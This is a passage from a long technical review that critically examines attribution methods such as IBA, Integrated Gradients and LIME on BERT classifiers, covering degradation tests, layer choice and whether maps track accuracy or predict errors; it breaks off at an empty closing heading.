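On AG News, IBA does worse than both IG and LIME. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract that it outperforms the two methods on four datasets, although their discussion singles out only IMDB and MNLI. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (2023), which extends the method to models that combine images and text, cites the BERT work as showing, without qualification, that IBA outperforms other methods on BERT too.

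The drops on AG News are all tiny, though, so I don't think the result counts seriously against IBA either. An article about football probably contains so many sporting words that the classifier stays confident whichever 11% of them is removed. If so, the test can hardly distinguish good maps from mediocre ones.

RTE is also weak evidence, because IBA's lead over IG is just 0.016 on 277 examples and Jiang and colleagues give no error bars. If the falls had a standard deviation of 0.2 across examples, each average would have a standard error of about 0.012.

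### Were the rivals set up fairly?

Limited GPU memory restricted LIME to 100 altered copies of each text and IG to 10 steps along its path. Processing 25,000 texts took about 13 hours for LIME, 10 for IBA and 2 for IG.

A hundred copies is very few for a long review. LIME fits one coefficient per word, so a review of 200 different words has twice as many unknowns as data points. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) measured the effect on BERT. They planted pairs of artificial tokens in IMDB reviews and made the order of each pair determine the label, so they knew which tokens the model relied on. The planted tokens made up 44% of the tokens in LIME's top two places with 100 copies, 70% with 1,000 and 71% with 3,000.

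IG's ten steps may have mattered less. Bastings and colleagues found little difference between 100 and 1,000 steps, and with a baseline of zeros even a single step did as well. The choice of baseline had a much larger effect. When they planted a single token in IMDB reviews, IG ranked it first 99% of the time with a baseline of mask tokens, 59% with zeros and 28% with padding tokens. Jiang and colleagues do not include IG's baseline in their list of settings.

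So the table compares IBA with one method that was run at a disadvantage and another whose most important setting is unknown. IBA's lead over the random ranking doesn't depend on either method, and it is large on IMDB and MNLI.

### The 2021 test on search results

*How Does BERT Rerank Passages?* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2021) applied IBA to a search system. The system first picks 1,000 candidate passages using BM25, a formula that scores passages by the words they share with the query. BERT then reads the query with each passage and gives a probability that the passage is relevant, and the system sorts the passages by that probability. The model was the 24-layer BERT-large, fine-tuned on MS MARCO, a collection of search queries and passages.

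The degradation test used 6,980 queries, this time with [CLS] and [SEP] left in place. Removing the top 11% of tokens lowered the probability by 0.565 for IBA, 0.265 for IG and 0.043 for LIME, compared with 0.135 for random removal.

Both papers also plot a "normalized probability drop". The name is misleading because the plotted value is the rescaled curve $d$ from the description of the degradation test, which gives the share of the probability that remains. In the text of the 2021 paper, Jiang and colleagues report drops of 61.3% for IBA and 29.0% for IG. Those figures match $1-d$, whereas their formula would give about 0.39 and 0.71, where lower is better.

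The 0.565 may come largely from deleting the query. Averages elsewhere in the paper imply that a query and passage together have about 86 tokens, so 11% is about nine tokens, which is also the average length of a query. Removing tokens from a ranking that simply put the query first would delete nearly all of the query, leaving nothing for the passage to be relevant to. That ranking can be produced without access to BERT. Random removal deletes only about one query token.

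IBA's maps do highlight words in passages. For a query about the pH of water, the top tokens include "acid" and "neutral" as well as "ph" and "water". But without a baseline that deletes the query, or a test that removes tokens only from the passage, we can't tell how much of IBA's lead comes from ranking query tokens highly.

### How LIME did worse than chance

Jiang and colleagues suggest that LIME's memory requirements may have reduced its quality. Too few samples would make its rankings noisy, which would explain a score close to random, but not one less than a third of the random score over thousands of queries. To score that low, LIME must have systematically ranked unimportant tokens near the top.

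This could happen in several ways. BERT's relevance scores are mostly close to 0 or 1, so if deleting a few query words sends the score to zero, most of LIME's altered copies would give the same output and the linear model would have little to fit. Many tokens might then get equal or near-zero coefficients, and if the program ordered those by their position in the text, for instance, it could rank passage tokens above query tokens. Another possibility is an error in the sign or the target class. These are guesses, and the published results don't show which, if any, is right.

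Whatever the cause, LIME's ranking result is weak evidence about LIME in general. On MNLI, with the same limit of 100 copies, LIME more than doubled the random score and slightly beat IG. The ranking result looks more like a failure of one configuration on one task, so beating it doesn't show that IBA works well.

### The choice of layer

IBA can produce a different map for every layer, so the user has to choose one. In 2020, Jiang and colleagues used the degradation test to compare all twelve layers of BERT-base on 1,000 random reviews from the IMDB test set. Layers 8 and 9 gave the steepest curves, followed by layer 1. The researchers used layer 9 for everything except RTE. In BERT-large, layer 16 of 24 did best on the same kind of test.

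The degradation test was therefore used both to help choose the method's settings and to evaluate it. The rival methods had no comparable search over their settings. I think the resulting bias is probably modest for MNLI, because the method still won easily on sentence pairs with a layer chosen on film reviews. For RTE, the paper used a different layer, 10, without explaining why, and a $\beta$ ten times larger. Jiang and colleagues set $\beta$ by a rule of thumb, at about ten times the ratio of the cross-entropy to the information term.

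Jiang and colleagues also argue from the comparison that the layers with the steepest curves contain the most important information for the prediction. They cite separate work in which stopping BERT at layer 8 or 9 gave results not much worse than running the whole network. The 2021 paper adds that layer 16 of 24 is at the same relative depth as the earlier result. That is true of layer 8 of 12, but the 2020 experiments mainly used layer 9, three quarters of the way up.

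The last layer of BERT-large is a problem for this interpretation. Its degradation curve falls slowly, which would ordinarily mean that the map is poor. However, the output layer uses only the [CLS] vector, so noise at any other position in layer 24 cannot affect the prediction, and a correct map has to give [CLS] nearly all the credit. IBA does make [CLS] the most important token there, but the test never removes [CLS]. It removes ordinary words in an order that means almost nothing at that depth, so the probability falls slowly. Jiang and colleagues give essentially this explanation.

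So a map that is right about its layer can still produce a slow curve. The comparison is useful for finding the layers where IBA ranks words well, but it can't identify the layers that hold the evidence. The [CLS] result also supports IBA, since the correct answer is known from the network's design and IBA found it, though this is an easy case.

Another difficulty is that Jiang and colleagues treat IBA's score for the position of "film" inside the network as the score of the word "film". In later layers this is less reliable, because by layer 9 that position also contains information from other words. Bastings and Filippova made the same objection to attention weights.

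Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) make a similar objection in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*. They trained a four-layer recurrent network on IMDB reviews. This type of network reads a text in order and carries information forward from word to word. In the example they show, IBA gave nearly every word a high score. They conclude that IBA does not suit every type of network, contrary to earlier descriptions of it. Moving the bottleneck to an early layer reduces the mixing but makes the normal approximation worse, so IBA overestimates the information. In one photograph, the broom that mattered for the prediction faded from the map as they moved the bottleneck towards the input. Their solution, InputIBA, uses a bottleneck in a deep layer to find a second one on the input.

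The BERT results partly answer this objection. Jiang and colleagues removed actual words from the input, rather than vectors from layer 9, and the probability fell much further than when they removed random words. BERT's positions evidently stay close enough to their original words for the map to be useful. But these results are averages, so a single map could still attribute one word's effect to its neighbour.

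More recent work on image models suggests that choosing one layer is a mistake. *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied networks with an architecture similar to BERT's. IBA maps of the same image differed between layers, especially layers that were far apart. The best layer also varied from image to image, and each layer gave the best map for an almost equal number of images.

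Their alternative, CoIBA, puts bottlenecks in many layers at once and has them share one noise weight for each position. On one standard model, deleting the highest-ranked pixels left an average score of 13.0 with CoIBA and 17.2 with IBA (lower is better). If BERT behaves the same way, layer 9 is a reasonable compromise across a dataset but a poor choice for many individual texts.

### What the maps suggested about ranking

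The 2021 paper also has evidence that doesn't depend on comparing removal curves. Jiang and colleagues took 105 queries and the 50 passages that BERT ranked highest for each. For each query-passage pair, they split IBA's top 20 tokens into those from the query and those from the passage, and measured the overlap as the number of distinct tokens in both groups divided by the number in either. The average overlap at each rank fell almost steadily from first place to fiftieth, with a rank correlation of −0.98. With all the tokens instead of the top 20, the correlation was −0.71. They argue that it is stronger with the top 20 because IBA picks out the tokens that BERT uses.

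This is suggestive, but the correlation could be stronger for other reasons. Including every token in a passage adds many common words and makes the measure depend on the passage's length. Any sensible selection of 20 tokens, such as the rarest words, might remove some of that noise. Jiang and colleagues don't report the correlation for IG's top 20, or for 20 tokens chosen without the model. The −0.98 is also calculated from fifty averages, so the relationship for a single query could be much weaker. And passages that share words with a query are often relevant, so BERT could rank them highly without relying on the shared words.

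The sentence-reordering experiment is better evidence, because it intervenes on the text and doesn't use IBA to measure the result. In the maps of 1,000 relevant passages, high-scoring tokens clustered near the beginning. Some clustering is inevitable, since every passage has a beginning and few have a 150th token. Jiang and colleagues therefore changed the order of the sentences while keeping each sentence intact:

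| Sentence order | Average probability of relevance | Relevant passage ranked first | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.939 | 27.6% | 0.411 |
| First two swapped | 0.920 | 21.9% | 0.362 |
| Random | 0.918 | 20.0% | 0.343 |
| Reversed | 0.897 | 18.1% | 0.332 |

Mean reciprocal rank gives each query a score of 1 if a relevant passage is ranked first, ½ if second, ⅓ if third and so on, then averages the scores. All three changes made the ranking worse, as would be expected from a preference for early information. The percentages are consistent with the same set of 105 queries. If that set was used, swapping two sentences reduced the number of queries with a relevant passage in first place by six, and reversing the order reduced it by ten.

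A preference for position isn't the only explanation, because reordering also separates pronouns from the names they refer to and puts conclusions before their premises. Other researchers had already found that changing the sentence order hurts BERT's rankings, so the maps didn't reveal a new effect. But unlike most heat maps in papers, they led to a prediction that could have failed, and the prediction was correct.

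In a follow-up on BERT's mistakes, Jiang and colleagues compared relevant passages with irrelevant ones that BERT had ranked above them. Query words appeared earlier in the irrelevant passages in 86.2% of cases. This figure makes the result look stronger than it is, because it uses only the most extreme irrelevant passage when there may be many for each relevant one. Averaging over the irrelevant passages instead reduces the figure to 63.8%.

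They also removed tokens starting with the lowest-scoring. The top passage could lose 22.5% of its tokens, on average, before it fell to second place. It is hard to know whether that is a lot without a random ranking of the tokens for comparison. When they removed the lowest-scoring tenth of the tokens from all the passages, the mean reciprocal rank averaged 0.311 and reached 0.392 at best, compared with 0.411 for intact passages. The average loss should have been smaller if those tokens were dispensable, unless the damage came from breaking up the sentences.

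### Checks that the two papers did not run

Several checks would have made the case for IBA on BERT much stronger:

- **Randomizing the model's weights.** Schulz and colleagues did this for image classifiers, and IBA's maps changed substantially. Jiang and colleagues mention in 2021 that some other methods fail the test, but they report no such test for IBA on BERT.
- **An untrained model as a baseline.** *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) found that attribution methods beat random scores on a measure of fidelity even when the text model had no training. Beating a random ranking is therefore a low bar.
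- **A planted shortcut.** Bastings and colleagues tested four types of method this way on BERT, but IBA was not among them.
- **Bottom-up removal with rivals.** The 2021 paper removes low-ranked tokens using IBA's maps only, and the 2020 paper removes tokens only from the top.
- **Cheaper rankings.** Neither paper compares IBA with occlusion, plain gradients or a rule such as "delete the query".
- **Repeated runs.** Schulz and colleagues warn that IBA's maps vary slightly from run to run because the optimisation is random. The BERT papers report no variation between runs or between separately fine-tuned models.
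- **A control for broken sentences.** Both papers delete tokens outright and measure the effect on a model that was fine-tuned on complete text.

### IBA on tasks with a known answer

*AttributionLab* (2023), a study by other researchers, tested IBA on image networks designed so that the relevant features were known in advance. When only evidence in favour of the prediction counted, IBA passed and was the most faithful of the three methods in its group. That restriction suits IBA because its scores can't be negative.

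De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, tested IBA on a small network that reads a string of digits and decides whether, say, 8 occurs more often than 1. The network was right more than 99% of the time, so it must have counted both digits, and a correct map should spread the credit evenly over every 8 and every 1. They measured each method's distance from that answer on a scale from 0 to about 0.69. IBA scored 0.18 and IG 0.27, while their own method, DiffMask, scored 0.00. IBA gave low scores to some digits that the network had to count, as one would expect from a loss that rewards keeping as little information as possible.

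De Cao and colleagues also show an IBA map for a BERT-based model that answers questions about a passage. When the model was asked where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, the map assigned most of the attribution to the answer itself. They call this misleading because DiffMask indicated that the model also used the word "practice" and the names of other places and teams. This is one example, and the evidence against IBA's map comes from DiffMask, the method they were proposing.

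## Do attribution maps track the model's prediction accuracy?

Deleting the words that a good map ranks highest usually makes a classifier less accurate, so maps track accuracy in that limited sense. The evidence is mixed for two other things people often expect, that a more accurate model will have better maps and that a map will reveal when a prediction is wrong. Much of this evidence comes from a few studies published between 2020 and 2022.

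### Accuracy as words disappear

The tests of IBA recorded the probability of a target class. An accuracy curve comes from the same removal procedure, but at each step the experimenter records the share of texts that the model labels correctly. For $N$ texts with correct labels $y_i$, and with $\hat y(x_i^{(k)})$ for the label that the model predicts after step $k$, the curve is

$$A(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat y(x_i^{(k)}) = y_i\right]$$

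where the bracket counts 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one.

In the invented worked example, map B barely beat the random order when scored by the average fall in probability, but it looked clearly better when scored only by label changes, as in an accuracy curve.

This advantage of map B comes from where the cut-off between the two labels, 0.5, happens to fall. After three removals the probability is 0.40 under map B and 0.55 in random order, on opposite sides of the cut-off. After two removals map B does worse than random order, at 0.80 against 0.70, but the accuracy curve doesn't show this because both probabilities are above 0.5. Averaging over thousands of texts smooths out such accidents, but texts near the cut-off still move the curve most, while a text that starts at 0.99 can lose almost half its probability without affecting it.

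Atanasova and colleagues replaced the top 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of tokens with mask tokens, and measured the model's F1 each time. F1 is a measure similar to accuracy that balances false alarms against missed cases, here averaged over the classes. They then summarized the results as one number, the area under the threshold-performance curve. Their printed formula uses the fall in performance, which would make a larger area better. Their results and commentary treat lower as better, so the figures must be areas under F1 itself. A score of 37 then means that F1 averaged roughly 0.37 across the thresholds.

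Accuracy can also rise when words go, and a faithful map can be the reason. Say a classifier calls a hostile review of a Spielberg film positive because of the director's name. A correct map of that prediction ranks "Spielberg" first. Deleting the name removes the cause of the mistake, and the label may change to the right one. The curve records the net result of losses and gains:

$$A(k) = A(0) - L(k) + G(k)$$

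Here $L(k)$ is the share of texts that went from right to wrong by step $k$, and $G(k)$ is the share that went from wrong to right. If the model gets 80 of 100 reviews right, removing the words highlighted by an excellent set of maps might turn 50 right answers wrong and 12 wrong answers right, leaving 42 correct. A weaker set might turn 45 right answers wrong and only 3 wrong answers right, leaving 38 correct. The weaker maps have the lower accuracy curve and so appear better, although removing their words changed only 48 predictions, compared with 62 for the excellent maps.

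Experimenters can avoid this by plotting correctly and incorrectly classified inputs separately, as Arras and colleagues did in 2016 for posts. Computing every map for the correct label also helps, because removing the evidence for that label should rarely turn a wrong prediction into a right one.

Separate curves for each class can reveal another problem. *Looking Deeper into Deep Learning Model* (2018) tested a convolutional network, which is a simpler classifier than BERT, on Yelp reviews. The experiment removed features of the embedded text in the order given by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and measured accuracy in per cent:

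| Features removed | Positive reviews, LRP | Positive reviews, random | Negative reviews, LRP | Negative reviews, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44.5 | 99.5 | 99.05 | 99.05 |
| 100 | 6.7 | 96.3 | 97.7 | 96.6 |
| 150 | 2.1 | 92.7 | 95.65 | 92.35 |

The maps do very well on the positive reviews but slightly worse than chance on the negative ones. The most likely explanation is that this network answers "negative" whenever it has lost its main evidence, so negative reviews keep their correct label whatever is removed. With equal numbers of both, overall accuracy after 150 removals would be about 49%, close to the 50% that a program would score by always answering "negative". On a second dataset, of reports labelled high or low risk, the default answer seems to have been "high risk", since accuracy fell to 6% for the low-risk reports but only to 89% for the high-risk ones.

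Any score that compares the model's outputs with the true labels also depends on how the model copes with altered text. *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025) works this out for a measure based on probabilities instead of accuracy. Let $v(S)$ be the improvement in performance when the model sees the features in $S$, compared with seeing none, and let $f_S$ be its output when everything outside $S$ has been altered. Then

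$$v(S) = D_{KL}(P_Y\,\|\,f_{\emptyset}) + I(f_S, Y) - CE(f_S)$$

The middle term is the information the output carries about the true label $Y$, which is what an experimenter wants to measure. The first term is a bias from the uninformative input, and it vanishes if the model's output on that input matches how common each label is. The last term is the model's calibration error on the altered inputs, which is the mismatch between its predicted probabilities and how often it is right. If BERT is badly overconfident about reviews with gaps, the same words will look less valuable than they are.

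### Do more accurate models get better maps?

The fullest comparison is still the one Atanasova and colleagues published in 2020. They used three kinds of classifier: a convolutional network (CNN), which processes short windows of neighbouring words; an LSTM, which processes the text in order and keeps a running memory; and BERT. They trained five copies of each from different random starting points, and kept five untrained copies of each with random weights.

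The classifiers were tested on three datasets with human rationales. The first, e-SNLI, has the same task as MNLI and contains 9,824 test pairs of sentences. The second contains long film reviews, averaging about 835 tokens, with only 199 in the test set. The third has 2,748 test tweets labelled by sentiment.

There were nine ways of making a map. Occlusion, sampled Shapley values and LIME supplied three. The other six came from the plain gradient, input times gradient and guided backpropagation (a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network), each reduced to one score per token both by the mean and by the L2 norm. Atanasova and colleagues then measured five properties:

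- **Agreement with human rationales**, using mean average precision, which is 1 if every word that the annotators marked ranks above every word that they didn't.
- **Confidence indication**, or how well a simple regression can predict the model's confidence from the map.
- **Faithfulness**, using the area under the threshold-performance curve.
- **Rationale consistency**, which checks whether two copies of a network that process a text in similar ways also get similar maps for it.
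- **Dataset consistency**, the same check for two texts in one network.

For the two consistency measures, they compared the networks' internal activations and correlated the differences in activations with the differences between maps.

This table gives the F1 of each classifier, then the best result that any of the nine methods achieved for it:

| | BERT | CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, e-SNLI | 0.892 | 0.768 | 0.793 |
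| F1, film reviews | 0.856 | 0.773 | 0.567 |
| F1, tweets | 0.781 | 0.730 | 0.727 |
| Human agreement, e-SNLI | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Human agreement, film reviews | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Human agreement, tweets | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Faithfulness area, e-SNLI (lower is better) | 37.1 | 31.6 | 38.0 |
| Faithfulness area, film reviews | 49.1 | 49.0 | 35.9 |
| Faithfulness area, tweets | 37.0 | 35.6 | 36.8 |

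BERT was the most accurate classifier on every dataset. It also agreed most with the annotators on e-SNLI and the film reviews, which led Atanasova and colleagues to suggest that a model's performance correlates with its agreement with annotators. They write that the other two networks always agreed less than BERT, but their detailed results show the CNN ahead on the tweets, with 0.82 to BERT's 0.77. The CNN also agreed with the annotators more than the LSTM did on e-SNLI, despite its lower F1. The three classifiers rank in the same order for accuracy and agreement only on the film reviews.

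Agreement scores from different datasets are not comparable, because annotators marked about half of a typical tweet but only 7% of a film review. A random ranking therefore scores 0.57 on the tweets and 0.08 on the reviews.

The untrained copies provide a more extreme test because they have learned nothing. On e-SNLI, training raised BERT's F1 from 0.167 to 0.892 and its plain-gradient maps' agreement with people from 0.26 to 0.61. On film reviews, training raised the LSTM's F1 from 0.36 to 0.57, but its maps' agreement with people barely changed, from 0.106 to 0.108. Both of the LSTM's agreement figures are higher than a random ranking would get, so part of that agreement must come from the text and the structure of the network.

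### The least accurate network with the best score

The faithfulness results seem to favour simple models, but less strongly than Atanasova and colleagues report. They say the CNN had the highest faithfulness for seven of the nine methods, and they suggest that networks with fewer components are easier to explain. In their detailed figures, the CNN comes first for six methods on e-SNLI, four on the tweets and none on the film reviews, where the LSTM comes first for all nine although its predictions were barely better than guessing.

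This happens because the area depends on the model's starting F1 as well as the map. A model that always gives the same answer on the film reviews scores an F1 of 0.33. The LSTM started at 0.567, so its curve could not fall far, and even a useless map would probably have given it an area below 57. BERT started at 0.856 and could fall much further. The starting F1 also matters on e-SNLI, where dividing each network's best area by its starting F1 gives almost the same figure for BERT (0.415) and the CNN (0.411). The comparison therefore gives little evidence that less accurate or simpler models have more faithful maps.

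Atanasova and colleagues also list only one random baseline for each dataset, although each network should have its own. If the film-review baseline applies to BERT, none of the nine methods clearly beat it. BERT's best area was 49.05, compared with 49.26 for random maps, and BERT's figure varied by about nine points between trained copies.

On the other two datasets, the largest differences for BERT came from the reduction, the method of combining the 768 numbers for each token into one. Input times gradient scored 37.1 on e-SNLI with the L2 norm and 57.0 with the mean, slightly worse than the random score of 56.1. On the tweets, the scores were 37.0 and 55.5. Switching from the L2 norm to the mean also lowered human agreement on e-SNLI from 0.62 to 0.36. The three gradient methods were within one point of each other on e-SNLI with the L2 norm, so a paper that reports "input times gradient"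 without naming the reduction omits the more important choice.

Atanasova and colleagues think averaging so many numbers smooths out the differences between tokens. Cancellation between positive and negative numbers probably matters too. The plain gradient scored 38.0 with either reduction, which would make sense if the software had dropped the signs before averaging.

They concluded that gradient methods do best overall, based on an average over all five properties, in which agreement with people counts as much as faithfulness. On BERT, LIME had the highest average for e-SNLI, and gradient methods with the L2 norm led on the other two datasets. The consistency measures should also be treated with some caution. Random maps of the CNN scored 0.43 for rationale consistency on the film reviews, where a sound measure would give them about zero.

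### Why accuracy raises agreement by itself

Even a reliable correlation between accuracy and agreement with human annotations would be hard to interpret. Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020) point out in *QUACKIE* that a more accurate classifier automatically improves agreement scores. The annotators marked reasons for the correct label, so we shouldn't expect the reasons behind a wrong prediction to match theirs.

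A calculation with invented agreement scores shows how much accuracy alone could raise a model's average. Suppose two models' maps both score 0.65 on correct predictions and 0.45 on wrong ones. A model that is right 77% of the time averages 0.604, and one that is right 89% of the time averages 0.628. The second model leads by 0.024 even though the maps are equally good, and this is the same as the gap between the best CNN and BERT results on e-SNLI. Atanasova and colleagues explained the correct label even when the model had predicted another, which should reduce the effect but may not remove it.

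Dropping the wrong predictions creates a different problem, because each model then has its own test set. Rychener and colleagues had this problem with their own benchmark, in which a model predicts whether a passage contains the answer to a question, and the sentence with the answer counts as the correct explanation. They kept only the passages where the model correctly detected an answer, which left 5,121 Reddit examples for one model and 7,882 for the other. They therefore provided the two trained models along with the benchmark, so that everyone who tests an attribution method explains the same predictions.

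Equally accurate models can also have different maps. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) studied models that make equivalent predictions but disagree about which features mattered. It proposes a reliability score for each input, based on how much a group of such models agree. When the score was above 0.7, a further model agreed with the group 89.2% of the time. Below 0.5, this fell to 34.1%, barely more than chance. The maps can disagree and still all be faithful, since one classifier can rely on "moving" and another on "Spielberg" and both can call the review positive. A model's accuracy therefore can't determine what its map should look like.

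### Scores outside the training domain

Moving a trained classifier to a new kind of text lowers its accuracy without changing its weights, which offers another way to look for a link between attribution maps and accuracy. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) did this with BERT in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*. They fine-tuned BERT on one of six review datasets and tested it on that dataset and two others. Three of the datasets covered films, restaurants and other businesses, and three covered Amazon products. They compared five attribution methods with random scores, using comprehensiveness and sufficiency averaged over the top 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. They scaled both measures so that higher is better.

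They expected faithfulness to fall along with accuracy. F1 did fall in all twelve transfers, though sometimes only slightly, but the faithfulness scores often rose. These are the results for BERT trained on Yelp reviews:

| Test set | F1 | Comprehensiveness, random | DeepLift | Scaled attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 96.9 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| SST (film review sentences) | 86.8 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
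| IMDB (full film reviews) | 88.6 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.34 |

DeepLift compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a blank input, and scaled attention multiplies attention weights by their gradients. DeepLift's scores rose on data from outside BERT's own domain, but the random scores rose just as much, so the rise doesn't show that DeepLift's maps improved. Its lead over the random scores was 0.04 on all three test sets.

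Random comprehensiveness rose in ten of the twelve transfers. Part of the reason may be the scaling, which divides the fall in probability by the fall for a blank input. If the blank input gets a probability of 0.50, a fall of 0.09 counts as 0.20 when the original probability was 0.95, but as 0.30 when it was 0.80. A model that gives its predictions lower probabilities on unfamiliar text can therefore get a higher score for the same fall.

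Chrysostomou and Aletras call the raw increases misleading and recommend judging a method by its margin over random scores. Only scaled attention always had a clear margin. When BERT moved from musical instruments to pantry products, random comprehensiveness was 0.27, higher than plain attention's 0.22 and DeepLift's 0.25. But even the margin doesn't track accuracy. Subtracting the random scores in their results shows that scaled attention's lead in comprehensiveness grew in six of the twelve transfers, shrank in five and stayed the same in one.

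*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) repeated this design but found that sufficiency and comprehensiveness were higher in the training domain than outside it, except for Yelp. It mainly tested a training procedure meant to make models more robust and their maps more faithful, so not all of its models were fine-tuned in the ordinary way. Still, the conflicting results suggest that BERT's scores don't generally rise or fall outside the training domain.

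Chrysostomou and Aletras also tested whether the highlighted words were enough to train an accurate classifier, by training a new BERT on only the top-ranked tokens of each text. On IMDB, with 2% of the tokens, scaled attention gave an F1 of 87.9, DeepLift 87.2 and IG 59.7, compared with 91.1 for full reviews. The original faithfulness scores hadn't predicted the gap between DeepLift and IG, which both had a sufficiency of 0.36 on IMDB. Across the test sets, the correlation between sufficiency and the new classifier's F1 ranged from −0.67 to 0.97. Each correlation compares only five methods, so most are very imprecise.

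High accuracy for the new classifier proves that the selected words contain information about the label, but not that the first BERT used them, since a classifier trained on a list of emotive adjectives might also be accurate.

A more recent comparison found the least faithful maps in the most accurate model. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, studied three BERT models that detect dementia from speech transcripts. The models were trained on health conversations and descriptions of a picture, then tested on 48 more picture descriptions. Two classified from the [CLS] position, as is usual, and the third predicted the masked word in a sentence about the patient's diagnosis.

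The sentence-completing model was right 82.9% of the time, and the two ordinary models were each right 80.8% of the time. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde made IG maps and ran two checks, masking the tokens that most supported "dementia" and then restoring them. Restoring the top half raised the dementia probability by 0.12 in both ordinary models but lowered it by 0.09 in the sentence-completing model. That model's highest-ranked words included "reach" and "cookies", which come from the picture and are not obvious signs of dementia.

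The accuracy gap is too small to support a general rule that better models have worse maps. Over five training runs, the gap is 199 correct decisions out of 240 against 194, an average of one transcript per run, and one of the ordinary models was better at ranking patients by risk. The faithfulness gap is more convincing, particularly because one of the ordinary models had the same prompt added to its input. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde suspect that IG can't easily assign some of the evidence to individual words because the third model makes its prediction by combining the transcript with the prompt at a single position.

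### Reading confidence from a map

A map might still reveal something about a single prediction, such as how confident the model is. Atanasova and colleagues test this on the premise that a confident prediction should have strong evidence for one class and against the rest. Each token gets a score for each class. They take the differences between the predicted class's score and the others, add them up over the text, and use a regression to predict the model's confidence from the totals.

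On e-SNLI, the regression's predictions of BERT's confidence were off by 0.087 on average with random maps and by 0.071 with sampled Shapley values, the best method with a complete set of results. The difference is small because BERT is nearly always confident, so guessing its average confidence already works well. Atanasova and colleagues therefore repeated the test with extra copies of the low-confidence examples in the regression's training data. The average error was then 0.276 for random maps, 0.158 for Shapley values and between 0.24 and 0.27 for the gradient methods. On film reviews, only Shapley values beat random maps in the repeated test.

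Perturbation methods were expected to do well because they compute their scores from changes in the model's output. The connection is almost exact for Shapley values, whose scores for a class always add up to the difference between the model's output on the full text and its output on a blank one. Their total therefore includes the confidence that the regression is supposed to predict.

The test result also doesn't depend on which word has which score. Shuffling a map's scores among the words of a review, moving the scores for all the classes together, would leave the totals and therefore the result unchanged. A map that assigned the score for "moving" to "a" would do just as well. Anyone with access to the classifier can already read its confidence from the output, so a map is useful here only if it adds something to that.

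### Using maps to predict mistakes

In *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, Ye and Durrett (2021) tested whether attribution maps add useful information. They took RoBERTa, a variant of BERT trained differently, and moved it to tasks where it made many mistakes. They then used a much simpler model, which they call a calibrator, to predict whether each of RoBERTa's answers was right.

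The calibrator doesn't see a heat map. It gets the total attribution for each kind of word, such as proper nouns in the question. With $\phi_i$ for the score of token $i$, the feature for a property $v$ is

$$F(v) = \sum_{i\,:\,\text{token } i \text{ has property } v}\phi_i$$

If the model answers a question about a named person while giving the name little weight, the answer may well be wrong. The calibrator learns such patterns from 500 labelled examples in the new domain. An important control used the same word properties without the attribution scores. These are the percentages of answers that each version classified correctly as right or wrong, averaged over 20 random splits:

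| New task | RoBERTa's own confidence | Word properties only | With LIME | With SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD-Adv (questions, with decoy sentences) | 62.6 | 63.6 | 70.3 | 69.3 |
| TriviaQA (questions) | 67.0 | 71.2 | 72.0 | 71.8 |
| HotpotQA (questions) | 63.1 | 64.7 | 65.7 | 65.3 |
| QNLI (does the sentence answer the question?) | 50.5 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 74.2 |
| MRPC (are two sentences paraphrases?) | 57.0 | 71.8 | 73.6 | 73.5 |

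The maps helped the calibrator on every task, but the gain was large only on SQuAD-Adv, where each passage has an added sentence that resembles the question and contains a false answer. There the maps could show whether that sentence had misled RoBERTa. If RoBERTa answered only the quarter of these questions that the calibrator rated most likely to be answered correctly, its F1 was 92.3 when the calibrator used LIME's maps and 82.9 when it used no maps. On the other four tasks, LIME added 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points.

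The results in the bottom two rows are less impressive than they look. RoBERTa was right about half the time on QNLI, which has two possible answers, so predicting whether it is right amounts to solving the task again, as Ye and Durrett acknowledge. Most of the calibrator's success at this came from the word properties, which don't require a map. Fine-tuning RoBERTa on the same 500 examples gave 80.7%, so the calibrator is mainly useful to people who can't retrain the model.

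There is also no single attribution pattern that always indicates a mistake. A calibrator trained on TriviaQA worked on HotpotQA too, and vice versa, but one trained on the decoy sentences did worse on both than RoBERTa's own confidence. So a developer would need labelled mistakes from each new domain, or at least from a similar one.

*CATfOOD* (2023) extended the approach with attention-based and gradient-based maps, along with features that describe the meaning of the top-ranked words. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reran the test with scores from a network trained to produce attributions directly. These predicted mistakes better than scores from a slower Shapley estimate with 2,000 samples. That result doesn't show whether the network's scores are less noisy or reflect patterns across many texts that help the calibrator but are of little use in explaining the individual prediction.

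People seem to gain less from maps than a trained calibrator does, at least for images. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people to judge whether an image classifier's label was right. On everyday images, some of them altered to fool the classifier, participants who saw only the label and its confidence were correct 72.4% of the time. Participants shown maps from two attribution methods were correct 72.6% and 73.9% of the time. Those shown a heat map from a program that finds the most conspicuous object, without consulting the classifier, were correct 72.1% of the time. The differences between the three kinds of heat map were not statistically significant. When the task was to tell dog breeds apart, one of the attribution methods significantly reduced people's accuracy, to 56.7% compared with 61.7% without a map.

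Jacovi and Goldberg would not count a better result as evidence of faithfulness either. They think how well people perform with an explanation reflects how plausibility correlates with the model's performance, and does not show whether the explanation describes the model.

### What the map of a mistake should look like

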